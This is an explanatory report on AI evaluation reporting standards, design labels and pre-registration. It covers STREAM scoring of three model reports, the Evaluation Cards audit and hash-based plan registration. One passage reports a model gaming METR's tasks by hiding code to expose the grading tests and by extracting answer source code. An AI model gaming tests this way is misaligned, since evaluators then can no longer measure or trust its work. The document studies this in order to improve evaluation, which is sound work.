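# Reporting standards and design labels for AI evaluation reports

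## What is a design label, and what could it tell a reader?

An AI evaluation report is a published account of tests that somebody ran on an AI model. Some reports stand alone, but many are chapters of a longer document, usually titled a model card or system card, that a developer publishes alongside a new model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts these tests have in common. Testers pick a capability to examine and write or borrow a set of tasks to represent it. They run a particular version of the model on those tasks, with particular prompts and tools, then score the outputs and usually compare the score with a baseline.

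The sentence that people quote from such a report is normally a safety claim, a statement about the model's risk that the tests are meant to support, such as "this model does not give dangerous help with biology". The tests produce a score on a limited set of tasks under one set of conditions, while the claim is about what anyone could get the model to do. How far the score supports the claim depends on how the testers worked. A design label is a short, standard statement, badge or grade from which a reader can learn one fact about how they worked, for instance that the developer never saw the test questions.

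Developers write many of these reports themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that several leading AI companies and government AI safety institutes regularly publish results of dangerous-capability tests and cite them to support claims about a model's level of risk. Outside groups also publish some reports. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes a supporting role for outside groups in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). Internal teams carry out the risk assessment, and outsiders may, "where appropriate", confirm claims, add independence of method and supply expertise. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing non-profit Humane Intelligence, said in a keynote that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" (quoted in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party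 Evaluations*).

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists policymakers, regulators, industry and individual consumers as readers of evaluation reports, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds investors and insurers. Few of these readers could rerun the tests, and some may not have permission to try. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school with its own experts in AI governance that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of the product it was buying. The vendor dropped the clause after late negotiations. The policy people whom Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Evaluation Cards*, a format for displaying test results, all stressed that policy readers need clear takeaways because they cannot sift through technical detail. A label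 is useful because most readers, unlike specialists, will not search an appendix for an evaluation's design.

### Reporting standards, quality standards and labels

A reporting standard is a list of what a report must state. Medicine has the best-known example, CONSORT, which dates from 1996 and covers randomised trials. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version and opens with a line from the statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". The standard has 30 items. Authors must say where and when they registered the trial, where a reader can find the protocol, who funded the trial, and what part the funder played in the analysis.

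A poor study can still satisfy a reporting standard. If researchers report that a trial's sponsor analysed the data and that they switched the main outcome halfway through, they have met the items on funding and protocol changes, but a sensible reader will trust the result less. Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020) wrote *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms* because researchers kept turning such checklists into scores for the quality of a paper, or even of the study behind it. The scores were also not comparable, since one team might call a report good if it met 70% of the items and another might require 80%. They point out that reviewers have separate instruments for judging the study itself, such as the Cochrane Risk of Bias tool, and that a complete report makes those instruments usable.

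Reporting quality and test quality are also separate in AI evaluation. STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose for chemical and biological tests, covers the quality of reporting but not the quality of the tests. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 AI evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on each of several headings. Under its rules, a report would earn the full 2 for review if it openly stated that nobody had reviewed the work and gave a reason. That is the right rule for measuring disclosure, but a reader who took the 2 as a sign of careful review would be wrong.

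A quality standard sets out what testers must do. Such guidance is recent for AI. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union that began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that the document covers testing by repeatable methods in which no human directly judges each answer. The document is intended for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

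A label can rest on a standard for the write-up, such as "reporting complete", or on a standard for the test itself, such as "questions withheld from the developer". A results page might use the same small green mark for both.

### Disclosures, badges and grades

The plainest label is a disclosure, such as "tested by the developer", which states a fact without judging it. Reuel and colleagues used this form in *Evaluation Cards*, which tags each result by whether the developer or a third party reported it. They chose not to add letter grades or pass marks. A disclosure is hard to accuse of bias, but the reader has to know why the fact matters. Someone who has never thought about why a company might test its own product leniently will learn little from it.

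A badge shows whether a paper or result meets a particular condition. Some journals, for example, print open science badges beside papers with shared data or pre-registered plans, and AI results now carry badges too. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, shows a "verified" badge beside some scores. According to its *Hub documentation*, this means that the evaluation ran on the company's own computing service with a particular piece of testing software. The group behind *Evaluation Cards* also awards a "verified" checkmark, which, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*, means that the numbers came through an account belonging to the organisation that submitted them. A developer could earn this checkmark with a test that it wrote, ran and scored alone. Both badges are accurate under their own rules, but a reader who sees "verified" beside a safety score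 will probably assume that somebody checked the result, and neither badge certifies that the test was a good one.

*Signaling the trustworthiness of science* (Jamieson, McNutt and colleagues, 2019) lists the properties of a strong signal. It should have one consistent meaning, and readers should be unable to miss it or mistake what it refers to. It should be hard to counterfeit and come from a source with no stake in the matter. Its design should suit its audience, with more nuance for researchers and less for everyone else. The two "verified" marks don't meet the first requirement, a consistent meaning.

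Grades express degree, as in the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits of AI companies. The levels run from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high). At AAL-1, a small team works for a few weeks to a few months, mostly through the kind of interface customers use, and largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditors spend months, rerun a sample of the company's internal tests and can remove every safeguard. The upper two levels require continuous monitoring, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that neither was feasible yet.

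A single grade merges time, access and independence into one number, so a reader cannot tell which of them was lacking. Brundage and colleagues partly fix this by listing, for each level, what an audit can and cannot detect, along with a sample conclusion. The sample for AAL-1 includes the words "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". It comes with a warning that such an audit cannot detect capabilities that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal. Elicitation means using prompts, tools or further training to get the most from a model.

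### Four facts worth labelling

Any detail of a test could go on a label. Four design features, meaning facts about how testers set up or ran an evaluation that affect how far to trust its result, recur in proposals for AI and have relatives in other sciences:

- Pre-registration is the recording of the questions, methods and decision rules, with a date, before anyone knows the results.
- Held-out data are test items that the developer has never had, or has at least kept out of training and tuning.
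- Independent testing is testing by a party that the developer does not control, though reports differ a good deal in how much independence they mean.
- Red-team access is what testers had to work with when they deliberately searched for ways to make the model behave harmfully: the public product, perhaps, or a version without safeguards, or the company's internal information.

### Why the design changes what a pass is worth

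Suppose that a model without some dangerous capability always passes a test for it, and that a reader, before seeing the result, puts the chance that a model has the capability at 20%. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the capability and 800 do not. If the test detects the capability half the time, 100 of the 200 models that have it fail, and the other 100 pass along with all 800 that don't. A pass therefore lowers the chance from 20% to 100 in 900, or about 11%. If the test detects the capability nine times in ten, only 20 models that have it pass, so a pass lowers the chance to 20 in 820, or about 2.4%.

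Both reports would carry the same conclusion, "no dangerous capability found". One leaves more than four times as much risk as the other.

This is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If *p* is the starting chance that the model has the capability, and *d* is the detection rate (the share of dangerous models that the test catches), then the chance after a pass is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]. The table gives the result for the reader above and for a more worried reader who starts at 50%.

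| Detection rate of the test | Chance after a pass, starting from 20% | Chance after a pass, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 25% | 16% | 43% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% |
| 75% | 6% | 20% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 1% |

The assumption that safe models always pass barely affects these figures. If one safe model in ten fails by mistake, the 11% becomes 12% and the 2.4% becomes 2.7%. The assumption matters far more when a model fails. If safe models always pass, a failure proves that the model is unsafe, however weak the test, but it is no longer conclusive if some safe models fail too.

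The four features matter mostly because they affect the detection rate. Access affects it most directly, since testers who use only the public product, with its filters on, may never see what the model would do for someone who had bypassed them. Pre-registration limits the developer's ability to choose which results to publish. Suppose a developer runs three versions of the weaker test, each with an independent 50% chance of catching the capability, and reports only one that the model passed. A dangerous model will pass at least one of the three 87.5% of the time, so the published pass only lowers the 20% chance that the model is dangerous to about 18%. If the developer had committed in advance to publishing all three results, three passes would lower it to 3%. An independent tester may also guard against this selection, provided the developer has no say over what is published.

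A "held-out" label matters more for a claim that a model refuses harmful requests than for a claim that it lacks a dangerous skill. The label addresses contamination, which is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in a model's training data. Ho and colleagues describe the usual result of contamination as an inflated score followed by poor performance in real use. On a test of dangerous knowledge, an inflated score makes the model look more dangerous, so contamination tends to produce false alarms. On a test of refusals, contamination can hide the danger, because a model trained on the test requests may refuse all of them and still comply with a new one.

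All these numbers are illustrative. Readers cannot infer a detection rate from a label, and a well-designed test can still use the wrong questions.

### Raising trust and improving judgement

People who propose labels often want them both to build trust and to inform decisions. McCaslin and colleagues hope that better reporting will increase public trust in safety claims and help governments avoid both excessive and insufficient caution. Jamieson and colleagues write mainly about sustaining the public's trust in science. The two aims coincide when the testing is good, but an accurate label should lower trust when the testing is weak, and a label that raises it anyway does harm.

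A reader who starts at 20%, sees a pass, and thinks the test was equally likely to be the weak one or the strong one should now estimate about 7%. A useful label would raise that estimate to 11% if the test was weak and lower it to 2.4% if it was strong. A badge that lowered the estimate to 4% in both cases would always raise trust, but it would move the reader closer to the right estimate only if the test was strong, and further from it if the test was weak.

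Any label should therefore change readers' confidence more when the feature it reports is stronger evidence. Showing that a label raises average confidence is not enough, because the 4% badge would do that too. A study has to compare readers who see the label on stronger testing with readers who see it on weaker testing. If "independently tested" reassures people equally whether the testers had three weeks with the public product or months with the safeguards off and access to the company's records, readers are responding to the phrase and have learned nothing about the quality of the test.

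## What do AI evaluation reports say about their own design today?

A design label can only include facts that someone has reported. If a developer tested a model with its safeguards on and left this out of the report, nobody outside the company can label the result correctly. Two teams have checked how often such facts are published. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) read the chemistry and biology tests in three developers' reports line by line for *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*. Reuel and colleagues used software to check roughly 100,000 published results for *Evaluation Cards*.

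### How STREAM works

Reed and colleagues scored the three reports with STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues built STREAM from an older checklist that one of them had written for reading developers' reports on weapons-related tests. The three lead authors separately extended the checklist, merged their drafts and collected comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then scored two recent model reports with a near-final version, and the team reworded the standard in response to their feedback.

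The first version applies to benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- Threat relevance (3 criteria): which danger the test bears on, which scores would count for or against it, and an example question.
- Test construction, grading and scoring (9): how many questions there were, in what format, who or what marked the answers, and how well the markers agreed.
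- Model elicitation (3): the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and what the testers did to get the best out of the model.
- Model performance (3): the scores, their uncertainty, and results under other test conditions.
- Baseline performance (5): how people did on the same test, or why the report has no human comparison.
- Results interpretation (5): the overall conclusion, the evidence that would have overturned it, forecasts of near-term performance, the time staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement among them.

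For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a whole point for adding the details required for "full credit". The information has to be in the report itself. If a developer uses a published benchmark but omits the human scores given in the benchmark's paper, the report gets no credit for them. This rule is strict, but it suits people who will read only the report.

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gives results for a private test of 33 questions called "Bioweapons knowledge questions", which it describes as covering "biological weapons" and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". One STREAM criterion is that a report include at least one question from each test, with a sample answer. The report has neither, so it scores 0. Anthropic could have earned 0.5 by printing one question and answer with the sensitive parts blacked out, and 1 by also saying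 whether the question was typical of the test. Reed and colleagues point out that without an example, readers can't tell whether the 33 questions require the model to recall facts or to reason and plan.

Another criterion is whether the report states which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate it with an invented multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices (science undergraduates) score 60%. The test is easier than helping someone with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% very probably lacks the dangerous skill. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has it, and the developer would need to test further. For full credit, the report must also state whether the developer chose these thresholds before or after running the test. A developer who chooses a threshold afterwards can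 set it just above the model's score.

STREAM therefore covers part of what a design label would need. It covers timing both here and under results interpretation, where a report should state whether the developer pre-registered the conditions that would prove its conclusion wrong. It also covers safeguards, because some developers have published results only for models with safeguards already applied. But the checklist has no question about who ran the test or whether the developer had kept the test items out of training.

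### Three reports against the standard

Reed and colleagues chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the scores describe the companies' reporting habits and can't show whether anyone ignored the standard. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately, then all three authors met to settle differences, occasionally by majority vote. Only one analyst made the first pass through the Gemini report. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Reed and both colleagues had helped to write STREAM, and they accept that other readers might score some items differently.

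All three reports include some version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and ProtocolQA. In VCT, which comes from the biosecurity group SecureBio, models must find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. ProtocolQA also covers laboratory protocols.

| Report | Applicable STREAM criteria met at least in part | Included | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA, 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biorisk questions | Human scores for VCT; a clear account of how OpenAI had changed ProtocolQA | Confidence intervals for VCT; how the choice of an easier VCT format might affect the result |
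| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | At most 11 of 23 for any test | Human scores for VCT; a threshold for each test | Confidence intervals for VCT; an example from the private bioweapons test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | At most 5 of 19 for any test | Labelled confidence intervals for VCT | Human scores |

Some of these omissions change what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached expert level. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison slightly favors the model because the experts had taken a harder version of VCT.

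The o3 report shows how much question format can matter. OpenAI ran VCT as multiple choice with one right answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, suggesting no improvement in virology troubleshooting. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report was out, so this was hardly concealment. But only a specialist would have known that the format might be hiding an improvement.

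Between them, the three reports met 16 of the standard's 28 criteria at least in part, including eight in full, which is better than any one report did alone. None of them met another seven, and these totals leave five criteria unaccounted for. A developer could therefore improve its report a good deal by copying its competitors. It could add many of the missing details, such as the number of questions or the human scores, from the benchmark's original paper.

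The seven gaps common to all three reports will be harder to fill. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Elicitation directly affects a test's detection rate. OpenAI writes that evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities", and without the details of elicitation, a reader cannot judge how far below the true level that bound might be.

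OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for internal use. Anthropic publishes a threshold for each test but doesn't explain how it would combine several results into a verdict. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk than expected, and revise it openly if they learn something new. They don't ask for binding rules, and a company may have good reasons to weigh its evidence as a whole. Developers can record such a set using a protocol for pre-registering AI evaluations, such as PREP-Eval.

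The comparison covered only three reports from one season, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed over time. The selection also favoured the better reports, because some other companies had published nothing on their flagship models or too little to score. The comparison did not cover red-team exercises or experiments on how much a model helps people.

Much company testing never appears in a report. Industry participants in *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop safety benchmarks, said they rely heavily on internal evaluations that their companies rarely share. The companies often update these tests using user logs and red-team findings. A published chapter may therefore omit the tests that the company's staff rely on most, and scoring the chapter against a checklist will not reveal the omission.

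### Evaluation Cards and their four signals

Reed and colleagues needed several readings and a round of meetings to score three reports. Reuel and colleagues automated a much shallower check so that it could cover thousands of models. Their software collects test results from a community repository, benchmark descriptions written by another program, and model catalogues. It then matches entries that refer to the same thing, since one source may write "gpt-4" and another "OpenAI GPT-4".

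Naming benchmarks precisely removes some confusion. People quote scores as a model, a benchmark and a number, as in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". Evaluation Cards trace that number to accuracy on the advanced-maths portion of the MATH-500 benchmark, as listed by the comparison site Artificial Analysis. Another "MATH" score might come from different questions and a different scoring rule.

For each result, or in one case each benchmark, the software works out four signals:

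| Signal | Question for the reader | How the software answers it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could somebody else rerun this test? | Flags a result that lacks the temperature (a setting for randomness) or the maximum output length; tests of AI agents also need the testing software, plan and limits | Ignores hardware and random seeds |
| Reporting completeness | How much has anyone documented about this benchmark? | Calculates the share of 28 fields that contain information | Measures whether information is there, not whether the test is rigorous |
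| Provenance | Who reported the score, and what risks does the benchmark carry? | Tags the source as the developer, a third party or a collaboration, and copies over known risks | Relies on what reporters state about their own relationship to the developer |
| Comparability | Do different reports of this score agree? | Flags differences above 5% and lists the settings that differ | Takes no account of chance variation |

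Readers can see these signals in two modes that draw on the same records. Summary mode, the default, is for regulators and other non-specialists, and research mode is for people who run or study evaluations. If a result lacks the prompting settings, research mode lists the missing fields, while summary mode displays the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Summary mode also explains in plain language what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

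The cards carry no grades or rankings because Reuel and colleagues want to make reporting choices visible without enforcing a standard. Readers are therefore less likely to assume that a well-documented test is a good one. But the completeness signal is a number between 0 and 1, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a grade.

Of the four design features, the cards show independence most directly, through the provenance tag. Reuel and colleagues based their framework on 52 papers on evaluation practice, and it also covers pre-registration, held-out items and contamination. They left many decisions about process out of the cards because evaluators rarely publish any record of them, and the team feared that a form full of unanswerable questions would discourage people. Instead, a card has a field for a link to a pre-registration.

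### What the audit found

The collection held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, according to the text of the paper (the abstract gives 101,843). The software grouped them into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a specific measure, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one basic reproducibility field. Maximum output length was missing from 95.6% of the combinations and temperature from 93.9%. The plan and the limits were missing for every test of AI agents.

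A result can fail this check because a single setting is missing, which does not make the test bad. Comparing developers with third parties is more informative. Across 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both had reported results, third parties filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and developers filled in 0.0%.

Second measurements are rare, with only one party reporting a result for 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark. That party is often an outsider rather than the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Several organisations had reported on the same measure in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of these (51.9%). Across all pairings with more than one reporting party, the share was 7.2%. Some disagreement is expected from chance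 alone, but a reader with only one score cannot detect any.

The benchmarks also had little documentation. The median benchmark had a completeness score of 10.7%, or three of 28 fields filled. All 635 had entries for the score and the type of score, but none had an entry for a pre-registration link.

A field can be empty even if someone did the work and wrote about it. The software found a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and those descriptions supply many of the fields. The median benchmark is probably among the two-thirds without a description, so its 10.7% may reflect the limits of the software as much as the habits of the people who built the benchmarks. Similarly, the pre-registration figure would be 0.0% whether no evaluator had ever pre-registered anything or some had but never put the link where the software could collect it. At most, it shows that a reader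 of this collection can't find a pre-registration for any benchmark in it.

The collection's results come from public testing software, leaderboards and community submissions, mostly for benchmarks of general capability such as mathematics and coding, so it is not a sample of safety claims. English-language tests and the largest models are over-represented. The biology chapters that Reed and colleagues read were better documented than these results. The audit's evidence is strongest for the everyday scores that developers and journalists quote to compare models, and the missing settings do make those scores hard to reproduce exactly. The 2025 reports are more relevant to a claim about biological weapons, although there are only three of them.

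### What evaluators agree on

Experts largely agree on the basics of what belongs in a report, which makes missing fields more surprising. Evals-Consensus, an initiative to build agreement on evaluation practices, started from a plan that the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes as effectively a pre-registered protocol. The initiative uses the Delphi method, in which a panel judges proposals over several rounds and sees the group's answers between rounds. The organisers sought people from government, policy, universities, industry and evaluation practice.

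By June the initiative had published its first guidance, after a public consultation. According to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations, and individuals and organisations around the world have signed an accompanying statement. The signatures show that the idea has support, but not how many people disagree with it. The field is also small. David Manheim, whom the Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them* introduces as the initiative's head of methodology, also co-wrote *Evaluation Cards*, so agreement between the two projects is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

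Government institutes have moved in the same direction. In February 2026, the international network of AI institutes announced several principles its members agreed on. One is that an evaluation needs a clear objective, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains is often to gather evidence for assessing a claim. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) lists reproducibility and transparency among the others. It also reports that the institutes had left open what information evaluators should share, and a label needs an answer to that question.

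According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the network's July 2026 guidance, evaluators should record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods, track versions of their code, and check the detailed results for errors. UK AISI expects agreement between the institutes to make evaluations easier to compare. The audit found that settings were the item most often missing, and a lack of expert advice is probably not the reason, since the guidance already covers them.

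The guidance helps much less with claims about safeguards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes red-team testing from the guidance's scope, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. It also excludes assessments of capability by human experts. The network thinks many of its practices apply to tests of AI agents, but it refers readers to other sources, including NIST AI 800-2, a guidance document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for the special difficulties of those tests. These include how reliably an agent performs, the design of the software around it and the closed environment in which it runs.

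Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada cites both documents as sources of best practice for disclosing results. A developer who followed the network's guidance would produce a well-documented capability benchmark, but would have to look elsewhere for rules on reporting a claim that its model refuses dangerous requests.

### Can a report disclose too much?

Developers have reasons to withhold some details. A sample question about a pathogen could reveal dangerous information, and an attacker could reuse the prompts that bring out a model's full ability. Elicitation methods can also have commercial value. Published test items could contaminate the training data of later models.

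One response is selective disclosure, in which the report states what it leaves out and someone outside the company sees the omitted material. Under STREAM, a developer can omit sensitive information without losing credit if it confirms in the report that it gave the information to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and if that party provides a statement about it. Reed and colleagues followed this rule in their scoring.

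They also suggest that the outside party go beyond receiving the file and, for elicitation, check whether the testers followed best practice and publicly attest to the answer. That attestation is a much stronger statement than an acknowledgement of receipt, so a label would have to distinguish the two. In both cases, the reader depends on the competence and independence of whoever signed.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a scheme for scoring safety papers from 0 to 2 on several principles, takes a similar approach to secrecy. A paper can score 2 for transparency while withholding some material if it lists what it withholds, justifies withholding it, explains how suitable people can get access, and gives a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. The last requirement is a useful addition to STREAM's rule. Information that would help an attacker this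 year may be common knowledge in two years, and a company has little reason to reconsider without a set date or condition.

Publishing one example question shows readers what kind of test was used, and Reed and colleagues judge that it carries far less risk of contamination than publishing the whole set. A developer worried about contamination can exclude that question from later scoring.

The objection applies mainly to the contents of a test. A report can give the date on which the developer fixed its thresholds, the name of the organisation that ran the test and the safeguards that were active without describing any pathogen. Elicitation is the hardest case, because the details that would let a specialist judge the testers' effort may also be the ones an attacker wants. Even there, a developer can state that its testers had a version of the model trained not to refuse, and how many weeks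 they spent on it, without publishing the prompts.

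## What does pre-registration of an AI evaluation show?

A pre-registration lets readers check what the testers of an AI model had decided before the results came in. Testers have to choose how to word the prompts, how to mark the answers, which runs to exclude and what score counts as a pass. Several options are usually defensible, and they can give different results. Testers who are still choosing when the results come in may, without meaning to cheat, settle on the options that give the answer they hoped for.

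If testers run five independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a falsely favourable result, the chance of at least one such result is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). With 20 analyses, it is 64%. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, which lowers the chance, but it still exceeds 5% unless the false results always occur together.

Picking the best of several analyses weakens a safety claim just as publishing only the successful run does. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing one fixed test. A reader who starts with a 20% suspicion that the model is dangerous should lower it to 1.2% after a pass, but only to 5.4% if the developer picked the most favorable of five such tests. The reader can correct for this only if the report mentions all five, for example by holding each to a 1% error rate, which brings the combined chance of error back to about 5%.

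AI makes this kind of search quick and inexpensive. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that psychologists have to recruit and pay people for every new version of an experiment, whereas another run of a language model takes seconds and costs pennies. She simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number you have just seen, under 2,430 combinations of model family, system prompt, question content and other settings. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could have chosen three models that agreed and presented the agreement as a check on the finding.

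Vaccaro discusses behavioural experiments, where researchers write their own prompts and no standard test exists. A published benchmark with a fixed scoring rule leaves less room for choice, but testers still choose the tools, the number of attempts and how to treat refusals.

### How PREP-Eval works

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, set out what they believe is the first step-by-step protocol for AI evaluation with pre-registration built in. They took its structure from a procedure for data-mining projects that dates from the late 1990s, and the registration step from medicine and psychology. It has six phases:

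1. Goals. The evaluators write down why they are testing, what they will measure, and what would count as success, including how much uncertainty they can accept.
2. Design. They compare the available methods, justify their choice and specify the analysis.
3. Plan. They set out a timetable, resources and outputs, and circulate the plan for comment. At step 3.2 they file everything so far in a repository that stamps it with the date.
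4. Data collection. They run pilots, then the full test, and clean the data.
5. Analysis. They explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and check how far the result depends on its assumptions.
6. Conclusions. They write up the findings and review the process. At step 6.4 they file the final report beside the original plan and explain every departure from it.

Departures from the plan are acceptable if the evaluators explain them. Pilots come after registration, so any change a pilot prompts becomes part of the record. Teams that revise often can keep the plan in version control, which saves each dated draft. Evaluators may make the registration public or show it only to a review board or a trusted outside party. If the plan is public, reviewers can ask for changes, which a team that had secretly finished the study would struggle to make.

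Carro and colleagues applied the protocol to six cases, including a red-team exercise to find prompts that often make GPT-3 produce false statements. They treat the main result of any evaluation as an estimate, so even a red team should aim to estimate a risk from the likelihood and impact of the failures it finds, rather than collect as many failures as possible. A team following the protocol would have to decide before the search who writes the prompts, who judges whether a statement is false, and what rate of falsehood counts as high. If the judges disagreed during the pilot and the team tightened its definition of "false", the final report would have to give both definitions and the reason for the change.

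Carro and colleagues applied the protocol to the GPT-3 exercise after it had taken place, to look for steps missing from the original paper. Four more of their six cases come from existing studies, and the other is hypothetical. The cases therefore show that the protocol fits many kinds of evaluation, but they can't show that registering a plan would have changed any result.

### Proving the date of a secret plan

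A developer can keep a sensitive plan private and still prove that it existed by publishing a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any length into a string of 64 letters and digits. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the same string.

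The developer hashes the plan, has an independent service timestamp the hash, and then runs the test. Afterwards it releases the plan to the public or to a single auditor, so that the recipient can compute the hash again. If the two hashes match, that exact file existed by that date. A short plan needs random text added before hashing, because otherwise an outsider could hash versions of the plan with every likely threshold until one matched the published hash.

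PRML, an open-source tool whose maker is raising money on the crowdfunding site Manifund, works this way. Before a run, the tester fills in nine fields, and the tool hashes them and obtains the timestamp. The maker says only that it "proves the bar was locked first." It doesn't prove that the result is correct. It also has no standard way yet to link the plan to evidence from the run, and the maker is seeking $13,000 to add one. Without that link, a developer could register a plan for one version of a model and report a test of another.

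A hash also can't show that the developer had not already run the test, or that the hashed plan was its only one. A developer could hash ten plans with ten different thresholds and later reveal the one whose threshold its model met. Readers could catch this only if the developer had to log all its hashes in one public place.

The maker of PRML looked for pass marks in 29 published case studies from a Singapore government programme that asks participants to publish them. A reader could work out the decision rule in three, and only one gave a number. The maker has an interest in finding such a gap. An assurance firm objected that it already fixes the criteria in its assessment plans before testing, so some of the missing pass marks may exist in private documents, where a reader cannot check their dates.

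The same fundraising page contains a good example of a recorded deviation. The maker had promised to stop developing the tool unless it met a test of demand by 1 December 2026, then moved the deadline to 1 February 2027 and widened what counted as demand. A dated correction gives the old and new versions, so a potential donor can see that the test became easier to pass.

### One model, three time horizons

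In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would mark its work, and on another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

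| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

A company arguing that its model is too weak to be dangerous would prefer the first figure, while one selling a coding assistant might prefer the last. METR already had a standard rule, which gives readers some assurance that it did not pick 11.3 hours because it was the lowest figure. A tester without an established method could provide the same assurance by registering a rule in advance.

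A registered rule would not have made the figure reliable, however, and METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which nobody observed, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. All three figures also depend on METR having spotted the cheating. A more useful plan would have included a rule for abandoning the measurement, such as reporting no headline figure if it varied more than threefold depending on how cheating was counted.

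METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A registration that covered only the time horizon would have placed no limits on how METR reached that conclusion from mixed evidence.

### What the biology trial registered

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a trial in which the registered analysis and a later one gave different impressions. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave about half access to both leading AI models and the internet. The rest had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five harmless tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.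 The primary endpoint, the one outcome named in advance as the main test, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Analysis | When the team chose it | With AI | Internet only | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, everyone | Before participants began | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | P = 0.759 |
| Growing cells, everyone | Before unblinding | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
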